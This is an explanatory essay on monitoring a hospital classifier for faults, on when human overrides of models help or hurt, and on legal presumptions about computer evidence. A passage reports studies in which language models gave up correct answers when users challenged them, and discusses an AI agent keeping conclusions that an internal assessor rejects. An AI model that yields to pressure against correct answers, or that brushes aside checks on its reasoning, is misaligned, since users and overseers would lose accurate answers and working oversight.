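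*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates how many cases detection takes by dividing the logarithm of the threshold by the average evidence per case, which is the average log likelihood ratio when the fault is present. In its example, the threshold is 100 and each case provides 0.05 units of evidence, so detection takes about 92 cases. Each case from the new scanner provides 0.77 units, so the estimate is six cases. The actual average is eight or nine, because one failure is never enough to reach 100 and the second usually takes the product of the likelihood ratios well past it.

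If the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 19, an alarm at 100 makes a fault 84% likely, not 99%.

### Monitoring without a specific suspicion

Often the hospital won't know what error rate a fault would cause, but it will know what rate it can tolerate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether a model has exceeded such a limit, ε. Each case multiplies the gambler's money by

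1 + λ(*z* − ε),

where *z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output, and λ sets the size of the bet. The monitor may choose λ from past cases but not from the current one. With ε at 2% and λ at 10, a failure multiplies the money by 10.8 and a correct output by 0.8. Three failures in ten then turn $1 into $264, but two turn it into only about $20. Showing that an error rate exceeds 2% therefore takes more evidence than telling 25% from 0.5%.

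Timans and colleagues compared this method with a simple running average in a task where conditions gradually worsened. When both used only the latest 50 cases to adapt, the running average detected violations after 77 steps on average and the betting method after 349. But the running average exceeded the permitted 10% false-alarm rate at 71% of the model settings tested, while the betting method exceeded it at none of them.

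A long record of correct outputs makes the betting method slower to detect a new problem, because the gambler loses a little money on every correct output. If the new scanner produced 100 correct outputs and then developed the 25% error rate, a gambler making the bets above would need more than 50 further cases on average to win back the losses. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart solves this by resetting the total to its starting value whenever it drops lower. The hospital can then no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, only how often false alarms occur on average. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts and Wald-style tests to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI that grades other AI systems. It notes that researchers have applied such tests retrospectively to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, the English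 doctor who murdered many of them.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) developed a monitor to detect any harmful change. It ranks each new error by size among earlier errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the gambler can't expect to profit. If the new errors tend to be larger, bets on large errors pay off. A separate monitor tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, such as younger patients, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so a harmless change is less likely to cause an alarm.

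WATCH detected harmful changes in three datasets after an average of 116, 173 and 190 cases, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%. An older sequential test took 537, 803 and 603. A version of WATCH that allowed one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average was slightly faster, at 102 to 156 cases. Still, if the hospital took 116 cases to detect a 25% error rate, about 29 patients would get a wrong label before then. The eight or nine cases in the audit were enough only because the hospital knew which scanner to suspect and what error rate to look for.

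Monitoring all images together would detect the fault much more slowly than monitoring the new scanner separately. If 2% of images come from the new scanner, its fault raises the overall error rate only from 0.5% to about 1%, and detecting that would take roughly 2,400 confirmed diagnoses. Farran's monitor had a similar weakness in simulations. It detected a sudden change in the whole data stream after 77 cases on average, but took 1,919 when the change began in one part of the data and spread. Its false-alarm rate was 3.8%.

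### Unreliable alarms

The guarantee against false alarms depends on assumptions that real data often violate. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached such a monitor to a program that continually corrected forecasts on five real data streams. At the 5% level, about seven false alarms would be expected in 135 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in all 135. Some of the real data may have contained genuine changes, but the same system also raised alarms on all 60 artificial streams that contained no change. On independent artificial scores, the monitor alone raised at most one alarm in 60 runs, so the program's own corrections evidently violated the assumptions. The program's response to the alarms then made its forecasts worse, at one point multiplying the error by 12.

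Han and Qu recommend publishing how often a monitor raises alarms on clean data. A hospital could estimate this rate for its own monitor by running it on data from a period when it knows the classifier worked well.

Monitors that compare inputs can also be unreliable because they have too few cases. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of data without any change. With 50 cases a day, a widely used index raised an alarm on all 30 days, so an alarm from batches that small would be worthless as evidence. The index sorts cases into ten bins, so each bin had only about five cases and its share varied greatly by chance. With 200 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days.

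Avoiding false alarms altogether can delay detection. *KAISEN* (2026) reports tests of a CUSUM monitor on models that predict patients' risk of disease. The monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial changes, after about 3,000 patients on average, with 27 false alarms. In a smaller test, a threshold strict enough to eliminate false alarms increased the average delay from 1.25 batches of patients to 5.25. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that sequential tests usually limit false alarms without guaranteeing that they will detect a fault. The absence of an alarm is therefore reassuring only if the monitor would have detected the fault in question quickly.

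### Searching for bad subgroups

Suppose nobody suspects the scanner, and an analyst instead searches 100 subgroups for high error rates. If all 100 are sound and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, about five will look faulty by chance. If one is faulty and the test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the analyst will flag about six subgroups on average, and each flagged subgroup will have only about a 14% chance of being the faulty one.

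The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each subgroup's result would have to be significant at the 0.05% level. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real faults. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms. It ranks the *L* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times *q*/*L*, where *q* is the permitted share. It then treats that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) also considers alpha-investing, which tests the most promising subgroups first and so uses what the analyst already suspects.

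A Bayesian calculation can account for the search by giving each subgroup a lower prior probability of a fault. If each of the 100 subgroups has a 0.05% chance of a fault like the scanner's, two failures in ten cases from one subgroup raise its probability to only 12%, compared with 93% for the scanner that the hospital already suspected. If ten new cases from that subgroup include two more failures, the probability rises to 97%. Counting the original two failures twice would also give 97%, but without any new evidence.

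Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give a real example of a pattern that disappeared. They tested whether 34 properties of questions were associated with Claude Haiku 4.5's errors on a set of long documents. For 20 of the properties, the error rate differed by at least ten percentage points between questions with and without the property. Only one of the 20, with a difference of 36 points, passed an uncorrected 5% test, and its difference shrank to 5 points on fresh questions. None of the 20 passed after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

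The model may still have had systematic errors. The audit used only 115 questions, and in simulations of audits this small, the researchers' method confirmed a true ten-point difference less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit, to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. Finding nothing in such a small audit therefore rules out only very large errors.

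### Regaining trust

Suppose a technician adjusts the new scanner, and the hospital thinks there is an even chance that this has fixed the fault. Ten correct outputs in a row would reduce the probability that the fault remains to 5.6% and the chance of a wrong output to 1.9%, just below the limit for checking. But this calculation assumes that the adjustment either worked completely or did nothing. If it had reduced the error rate to 3%, the scanner would still have a 74% chance of producing ten correct outputs in a row.

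The hospital can also rule out intermediate rates by using the rule of three. If *n* independent cases contain no failures, the error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule works because a scanner with an error rate of 3/*n* has about a 5% chance of producing *n* correct outputs in a row. The hospital therefore needs about 600 cases without a failure to show that the error rate is below 0.5%.

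| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Chance that a scanner with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 86% |
| 2% | 150 | 47% |
| 0.5% | 600 | 5% |

The strictest test is a bad one for this purpose because it would lead the hospital to reject a scanner exactly as good as the old ones 95% of the time. A better target is the 2% limit for checking, with some allowance for bad luck. Passing a test that allows one failure in about 240 cases also shows that the error rate is below 2%, and a scanner with a 0.5% error rate would pass about two-thirds of the time.

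The hospital must choose the test before starting it. If it restarted the count after every failure until it got 150 correct cases in a row, even a classifier with a 3% error rate would eventually pass. The cases must also be new and similar to those the classifier will be used on, because otherwise even a long test record proves little.

In the meantime, the hospital can still use the classifier with extra checks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach, called confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving cars. Operators limit the risk at first and relax the limits as evidence of safe driving accumulates. The hospital could have radiologists read every image from the adjusted scanner at first and then a shrinking random sample. Those readings would protect patients and supply the cases for the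 test.

The same paper cites methods for counting a system's record from before a change, if there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. A hospital that installs a bug fix for its classifier may be able to count part of the old record. It couldn't do so after changing scanners, because it would have no reason to think the classifier would do better on the new scanner's images.

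## When overriding makes decisions worse

While the hospital collects confirmed diagnoses from the new scanner, its doctors can overrule the classifier whenever they think a label is wrong. Since the 1950s, researchers comparing people with statistical predictions have often found that people who overrule good predictions make them worse, so leaving the final decision to a doctor may be less cautious than it looks.

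### Formulas and broken legs

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' informal judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in every study, once one result that Meehl had wrongly scored for the clinicians is corrected to a tie. Many of the formulas were crude, and in several studies the clinicians had all the data used in the formula plus extra information.

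In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so clinicians did about as well or better in more than half. The formulas' advantage is modest, but it leaves little support for the idea that experts' adjustments generally improve predictions.

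Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should abandon the 90% estimate because a broken leg is easy to verify and keeps almost everyone at home. The formula doesn't account for it because it is too rare to appear in the data.

Few facts are that decisive, and the more reliable a prediction is, the stronger the fact has to be. When the answer is yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, reversing the answer improves the decision only if the fact's likelihood ratio in favour of an error exceeds the odds that the answer is right. If a prediction has a 90% chance of being right, the ratio must exceed 9. For the hospital's classifier, it must exceed 199 on the old scanners but only 3 on the new one.

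In *Science* in 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it, so they make more wrong changes than right ones. Even a perceptive doctor can do this. Suppose a doctor recognises 80% of the classifier's wrong labels, mistakes only 5% of its right labels for wrong ones, and reverses every label that seems wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 labels from each type of scanner.

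| | Old scanners | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before the doctor acts | 5 | 250 |
| Wrong labels the doctor corrects | 4 | 200 |
| Right labels the doctor spoils | 50 | 38 |
| Wrong labels afterwards | 51 | 88 |

The doctor is equally skilled in both columns, but makes ten times as many errors as the classifier on the old scanners and removes most of the classifier's errors on the new one. The doctor may well remember the four errors corrected on the old scanners, but nobody will learn about the 50 correct labels made wrong unless the hospital also follows up the patients whose labels the doctor reversed.

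### Bail judges

To measure the effect of overrides, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this for bail decisions in a large American city. An algorithm fitted to past cases scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again before trial) and recommended release or detention. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

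A strict judge can have a low misconduct rate by releasing few people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers could therefore plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the line to estimate misconduct for a judge who released everyone.

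Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff about aggravating factors. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable change in misconduct. In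 a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money.

Angelova and colleagues also trained an algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the recorded data. The stronger judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that the other information they used was helpful. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation of them, so their extra information seems to have added mostly noise.

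These estimates depend on extending the trend lines correctly. If the researchers had ignored the near-random assignment and considered only the best and worst possible behaviour of detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so a court can't use them to decide which judges should keep the power to override.

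Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. When doctors treating an irregular heartbeat departed from guidelines, measurable differences between patients usually didn't justify the departure. However, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less closely than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

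A judge's decision to follow or override a recommendation doesn't always show what the judge believes. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. A recommendation may change the consequences a judge could face for a decision, for instance by offering some protection from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal after the vote. Misconduct hardly changed. If a hospital's doctors rarely override its classifier, the hospital can't conclude from this that the doctors have found little evidence against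 it.

### When the algorithm is the weaker one

The argument against overriding assumes that the algorithm is more accurate than the person when they disagree, which isn't always true in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on algorithms that predict whether defendants or convicts will reoffend or miss a court date. The pretrial tools had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, so a judge with good additional information could plausibly improve on them.

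The review describes the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which included 1,891 cases. The court followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time when they were available, but the trial detected no difference in accuracy between decisions made with and without them. In a 2025 analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the tool alone with human decisions alone, and found that the tool made more errors and recommended cash bail too readily. Following this tool every time would probably have made decisions worse.

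The null result may not predict what would happen if a court used the tool in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the trial had only one judge, who saw the tool's score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all cases alike might ignore a score that is missing from half of them. The worry is reasonable, but Raji and Liu support it with a mathematical model and simulated decisions, not with observations of judges in other trials.

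Other studies in the review favour the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, which is easy to notice, and were especially likely to release high-risk people whose charge was minor. Rambachan reanalysed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a model's decisions only where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether it was better to replace all the decisions depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct.

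Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found that judges often override the tools and show no sign of relying on them too much. In one state, the recommendations' influence declined over time. The tools have low accuracy, and most use older, simpler statistics, so these results are limited evidence about overriding a classifier that is right 99.5% of the time.

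### What people know that a model does not

People have the best case for overriding a model when they hold relevant information that it lacks. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for such cases among 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they fitted a large set of simple decision rules that predicted the magistrate's rulings about equally well. They picked out the rulings that every rule got wrong, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate.

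The researchers read the files for a sample of these rulings. Each ruling involved an error in the data or forms, charges from outside the county that the dataset did not include, or case details that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded. The hospital's doctors might meet similar exceptions, such as an image filed under the wrong name or a patient whose anatomy had been changed by surgery elsewhere.

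This evidence shows where exceptions come from but not whether the magistrates handled them well, because the rules predicted rulings, not what defendants later did. Someone who already knows that a ruling was unusual can also easily find some distinctive detail in the file. In a separate test, the same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, so at least some of their departures from each other's rules must reflect who heard the case.

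College advisers talk with students, so they have more opportunity to learn something new than the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, who usually decided from a written report before the hearing. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,507 meetings between advisers and 424 students at Georgia State University. The advisers had software that scored each student's academic risk. In one real case that closely resembles the broken-leg example, a student's medical condition made long walks difficult, so the adviser arranged classes in nearby rooms.

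The researchers tested whether advisers' actions carried information about students' later results that administrative data did not. They paired students with nearly identical recorded data, then repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs at random. If the actions reflected only the recorded data and had no effect on students, the real actions should have predicted grades or enrolment no better than the swapped ones. Five of 20 types of action passed the test, and these made up 67% of all the advisers' actions.

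Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expertise. They proved that data of this kind can't establish expertise, because a helpful action aimed at the right students can produce the same pattern as one with no such benefit. Three of the five types of action were associated with worse results. The advisers may have recognised students in trouble, or the actions may have done harm. In their notes, the advisers mention money problems, family circumstances and career plans, which supports the first explanation. But the historical risk scores were unavailable, so the study can't show whether the advisers improved on the software when they disagreed with it.

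In its randomised trial, the programme as a whole raised Georgia State's graduation rate by seven percentage points after six years. The trial found no significant benefit at any of the other ten institutions, so the Georgia State result is weak support for adding human discretion elsewhere.

### Judging a veto on the cases it changes

If a hospital lets an expert with an excellent overall record veto any label, the expert's record might still be poor on the labels where the veto makes a difference. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) uses an invented example to show how this can happen. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while judging that the belief is unjustified. Agolli argues that such an AI agent can sometimes do better by keeping the belief, and the calculation applies equally to people who check models.

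Suppose an AI agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable outside reviewer has warned that the reasoning behind each one was defective. The warnings are right about 900 of them and wrong about the other 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses one point, and giving up a conclusion scores zero. Giving up all 1,000 scores 0, while keeping them all scores 100 − 900, or −800. An agent with no other information should follow the warnings.

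Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that appears for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it scores 95 − 45, or +50. The score is positive because the signal is 19 times as common among sound conclusions as among unsound ones, which outweighs the 9 to 1 odds against a warned conclusion being sound.

A separate part of the agent, the assessor, judges whether each conclusion is justified. It can't use the signal but has its own cue, such as the result of an imperfect check. It approves a conclusion when the cue is present and rejects it otherwise.

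| Signal | Assessor's cue | Sound | Unsound | Agent | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The assessor is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, a better record than the outside reviewer's. But 836 of those 920 are unsound conclusions that the agent would give up anyway. A veto would change only the 101 cases in which the agent keeps a conclusion and the assessor rejects it. The assessor is wrong in 57 of those cases, so the veto would lower the score from 50 to 37.

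A rule for overriding must therefore be judged on the cases it changes. If removing an unsound conclusion does as much good as removing a sound one does harm, a veto helps only if more than half of the conclusions it removes are unsound, however accurate the assessor is on other cases. Angelova and colleagues applied much the same standard to the bail judges when they estimated how the judges' departures from the algorithm affected misconduct. For the hospital, the relevant figure is how often the doctor is right when the doctor and the classifier disagree, counted separately for the old and new scanners.

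The rate at which two sources disagree is not enough to show which should prevail. Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions are sound, the agent keeps 140, and the assessor rejects every one. In one group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so a veto lowers the score from +50 to 0. In the other, only 45 are sound, so a veto raises it from −50 to 0. Someone who saw only the warnings, the agent's decisions and the assessor's verdicts could not tell the groups apart.

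An assessor that shouldn't have a veto can still help an agent choose which conclusions to check. In the main example, 44% of the kept conclusions that the assessor rejects are unsound, compared with 3% of those it approves. Suppose the agent must decide which kept conclusions to report, with the same points at stake, and can run a check that always reveals whether a conclusion is sound. Each check deducts 0.2 points. Reporting everything unchecked scores 50, and withholding the conclusions the assessor rejects scores 37. Checking the rejected ones and reporting those that pass, along with all the approved ones, scores 73.8.

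The result depends on numbers that Agolli chose, including the equal weights, the cues and the penalty for a check. If the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were two points instead of one, the veto would raise the score from 5 to 36. Agolli acknowledges that no study has measured a signal of sound reasoning inside an AI system, and that no current system is known to have this structure. Researchers have found internal signals of whether answers are correct, but a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and one set of detectors transferred poorly between datasets. The example proves that a reliable assessor can make bad overrides, but not that AI systems should ignore signs that their reasoning is unsound.

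In some studies, language models have overridden their own correct answers. Agolli cites one from 2024 in which models reviewed their answers without outside feedback and changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Others from 2023 and 2024 found that models gave up correct answers when users challenged them. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to assume that another round of review will improve an answer.

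### How people respond to a model's errors

People often respond to errors by distrusting the whole model. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and had therefore seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

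A few errors are a poor reason to abandon a good model. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 independent cases, so a doctor who stopped trusting it after one mistake would probably do so within those 100 cases.

In Raji and Liu's simple model of this loss of trust, a person becomes less likely to follow the algorithm's next recommendation as its past error rate rises. That rate combines all past cases, so a doctor who relied on it would override too many labels from the old scanners and too few from the new one.

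Trust can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In another of Raji and Liu's models, people have limited time and follow fewer recommendations as the share of "high risk" predictions grows. Raji and Liu also cite a finding that even a few bad sepsis predictions can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding to warnings. These models are hypotheses about behaviour, but they suggest that a hospital should not take every drop in compliance as evidence of a fault.

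The opposite mistake is automation bias, following a system's output when other evidence should override it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested it with a deliberately biased model. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The biased model made predictable errors, such as giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

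| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good. Explanations reduced that harm by only about two points, which was not statistically significant. The clinicians were reading descriptions rather than treating patients, but these results give little support for using explanations to protect against systematic error.

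Explanations helped much more in the experiment with wolves and huskies, where most students who had trusted a bad classifier changed their minds after seeing that it relied on snow. But that flaw was obvious, and the students only had to decide whether to trust the classifier. Jabbour's clinicians had to notice a subtler flaw and also work out the right diagnosis without the model's help.

People can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias because they can react only to errors they notice. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments saw the outcomes and so knew when the algorithm had failed, but the clinicians in Jabbour's did not see a record of the biased model's errors. Systematic errors are especially easy to miss when the model's confidence stays high, so users may trust a model too much on its worst cases and, after seeing a few unrelated errors, too little on the rest. Schechtman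 and colleagues cite a study by Balakrishnan and others that fits this account. People in that study blended their own judgement with an algorithm's, but relied on the algorithm too much when they had valuable insights and too little when they didn't.

Recent evidence is also mixed. In the 2026 study of AI safety questions, human committees that saw a model's candidate answers did worse on the questions the model got wrong than committees that worked unaided, as automation bias would predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no such problem among judges. In one laboratory study they review, participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

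More information helps only if people can use it on the case at hand. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not help radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. At the hospital, it may be most useful to tell doctors that one in four of the classifier's confident labels on the new scanner's images is wrong. A highlighted X-ray would not give them this error rate, and a general warning about AI would also lower their trust in the labels on the old scanners' images.

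## Who has to prove that the model is right or wrong

The hospital can tell its doctors the new scanner's error rate because it has both the labels and the confirmed diagnoses. A patient who suspects a wrong label has neither, so they can't audit the classifier. When nobody can show whether a system was right, someone still has to decide whether to rely on its output.

In court, one side has the burden of proof, the duty to convince the court of a claim. If that side fails, it loses on that claim. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be, from "more likely than not" up to "beyond reasonable doubt" for a criminal conviction.

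A legal system can presume that a machine works until somebody produces evidence of a fault, or it can require whoever relies on the machine's output to prove first that the machine works. The choice matters most when evidence is missing, as it usually is for people outside the organisation that runs the machine.

### Section 69 and its repeal

England and Wales have tried both rules. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer-produced documents inadmissible unless the party relying on them met two conditions, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out. The party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate. It also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

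This requirement became harder to satisfy as computer records multiplied. The Law Gazette reported one complaint that prosecutions might fail simply because the evidence did not meet technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Stephen Mason, who edits a legal textbook on electronic evidence, writes in *Counsel* magazine that the Crown Prosecution Service and the Post Office wanted the repeal.

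Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since 2000, courts have presumed under common law (law made by judges) that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. Contrary evidence can rebut this presumption, and in principle undercutting evidence is enough. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it was working. Mason notes that this proof must meet the criminal standard.

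The Law Commission questioned whether a defendant who knew nothing about how the machine worked could realistically provide evidence of a malfunction. It answered that courts would demand very little from such a defendant, and would not convict merely because the defence had failed to produce evidence it could not get. That safeguard depended entirely on how courts applied the presumption.

### The Post Office convictions

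Horizon was the accounting system in Britain's post office branches. It followed rules written by programmers and was not a learned model, but people accused because of its figures had the same difficulty as anyone disputing a model they cannot inspect. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran it. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. In December 2019, a High Court judge concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls.

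Subpostmasters could see the shortfall on the screen but not the bug that caused it. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept records of known errors, but the accused generally had no access to them. Mason argues that they therefore had no way to rebut the presumption, however low the formal threshold was.

A court can reasonably treat a defendant's failure to find a fault as a sign that there was none only if the defendant would probably have found one. The same applies to a missing warning from a model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault produced the disputed record. If defendants with full access to the error records would find such a fault 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance of a fault to 0.5%. If defendants without access would find it only 2% of the time, their unsuccessful search lowers the chance only to 4.9%.

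The general reliability of computers was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because prosecutors brought cases only where Horizon had reported something unusual. Suppose that among a million monthly branch accounts, 100 show a false shortfall and another 100 show a real one caused by theft. The software would be correct for 99.99% of the accounts, but half of the shortfalls it reported would be false.

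It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed. In its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, says that to its author's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case.

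A presumption can influence a trial without anyone quoting it, because it determines which side has to look for evidence. Still, section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. It would have forced the Post Office to offer evidence that Horizon was working, but a witness who did not know about the bugs, or concealed them, could have given it, so the defendants needed the error records with or without section 69.

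### Attempts to change the presumption

In 2022 a justice minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption. The next government held a call for evidence from January to April 2025. The Ministry of Justice proposed that any reform cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The boundary is hard to draw, since a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's signal.

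Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, proposed three tiers of scrutiny, the strictest for systems with probabilistic outputs, and wanted to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. This would treat a learned model more strictly than a program that only stores records. The distinction seems sensible because a learned model can produce a false output while the computer running it works exactly as designed, so proof that the computer was "operating properly" would not show that the output was correct.

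Peers tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew that amendment and offered a less demanding one in March. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in any of three situations:

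- Nobody challenges it.
- The court thinks nobody could reasonably challenge it.
- The court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

This would have avoided the expense of proving reliability in undisputed cases. But a defendant who doesn't know that a fault exists may not challenge the evidence, so the new rule would also have needed a way to get the error records to the defence.

Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. The Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot had met the minister responsible, Baroness Levitt, and thought she meant to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. According to Parallel Parliament, he also described a letter in which she compared other countries. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, German systems must pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process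 for authentication. Arbuthnot said that criminal justice in these countries had not stopped working. This is some evidence against the concern that such requirements would cause delays, though he gave no figures on how long trials take there or how strictly courts apply the requirements.

The ministry had promised to publish a summary of the responses to its call for evidence "in due course". In the March debate, Lord Keen, another Conservative, was still asking what had come of it.

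Procedural rules may not be enough to replace the presumption. The agenda of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) for 1 May included rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence as hearsay, but the amending rules the committee made in June left the part on hearsay unchanged. At its June meeting, the committee also agreed that its rules could not determine the admissibility of expert evidence, which remains a matter for common law. If the same limit applies to the presumption, the committee could require parties to disclose more about their software, but only judges or Parliament could remove the presumption. Chakrabarti argued in February that removing it needed legislation.

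### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

US federal courts have considered putting the burden on whoever offers an AI system's output. Draft Rule 707, published for comment in the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate, Bankruptcy, Civil, and Criminal* (2025), applies to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. That evidence would have to meet Rule 702, the standard for expert testimony, if the same evidence from a person would have to meet it. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

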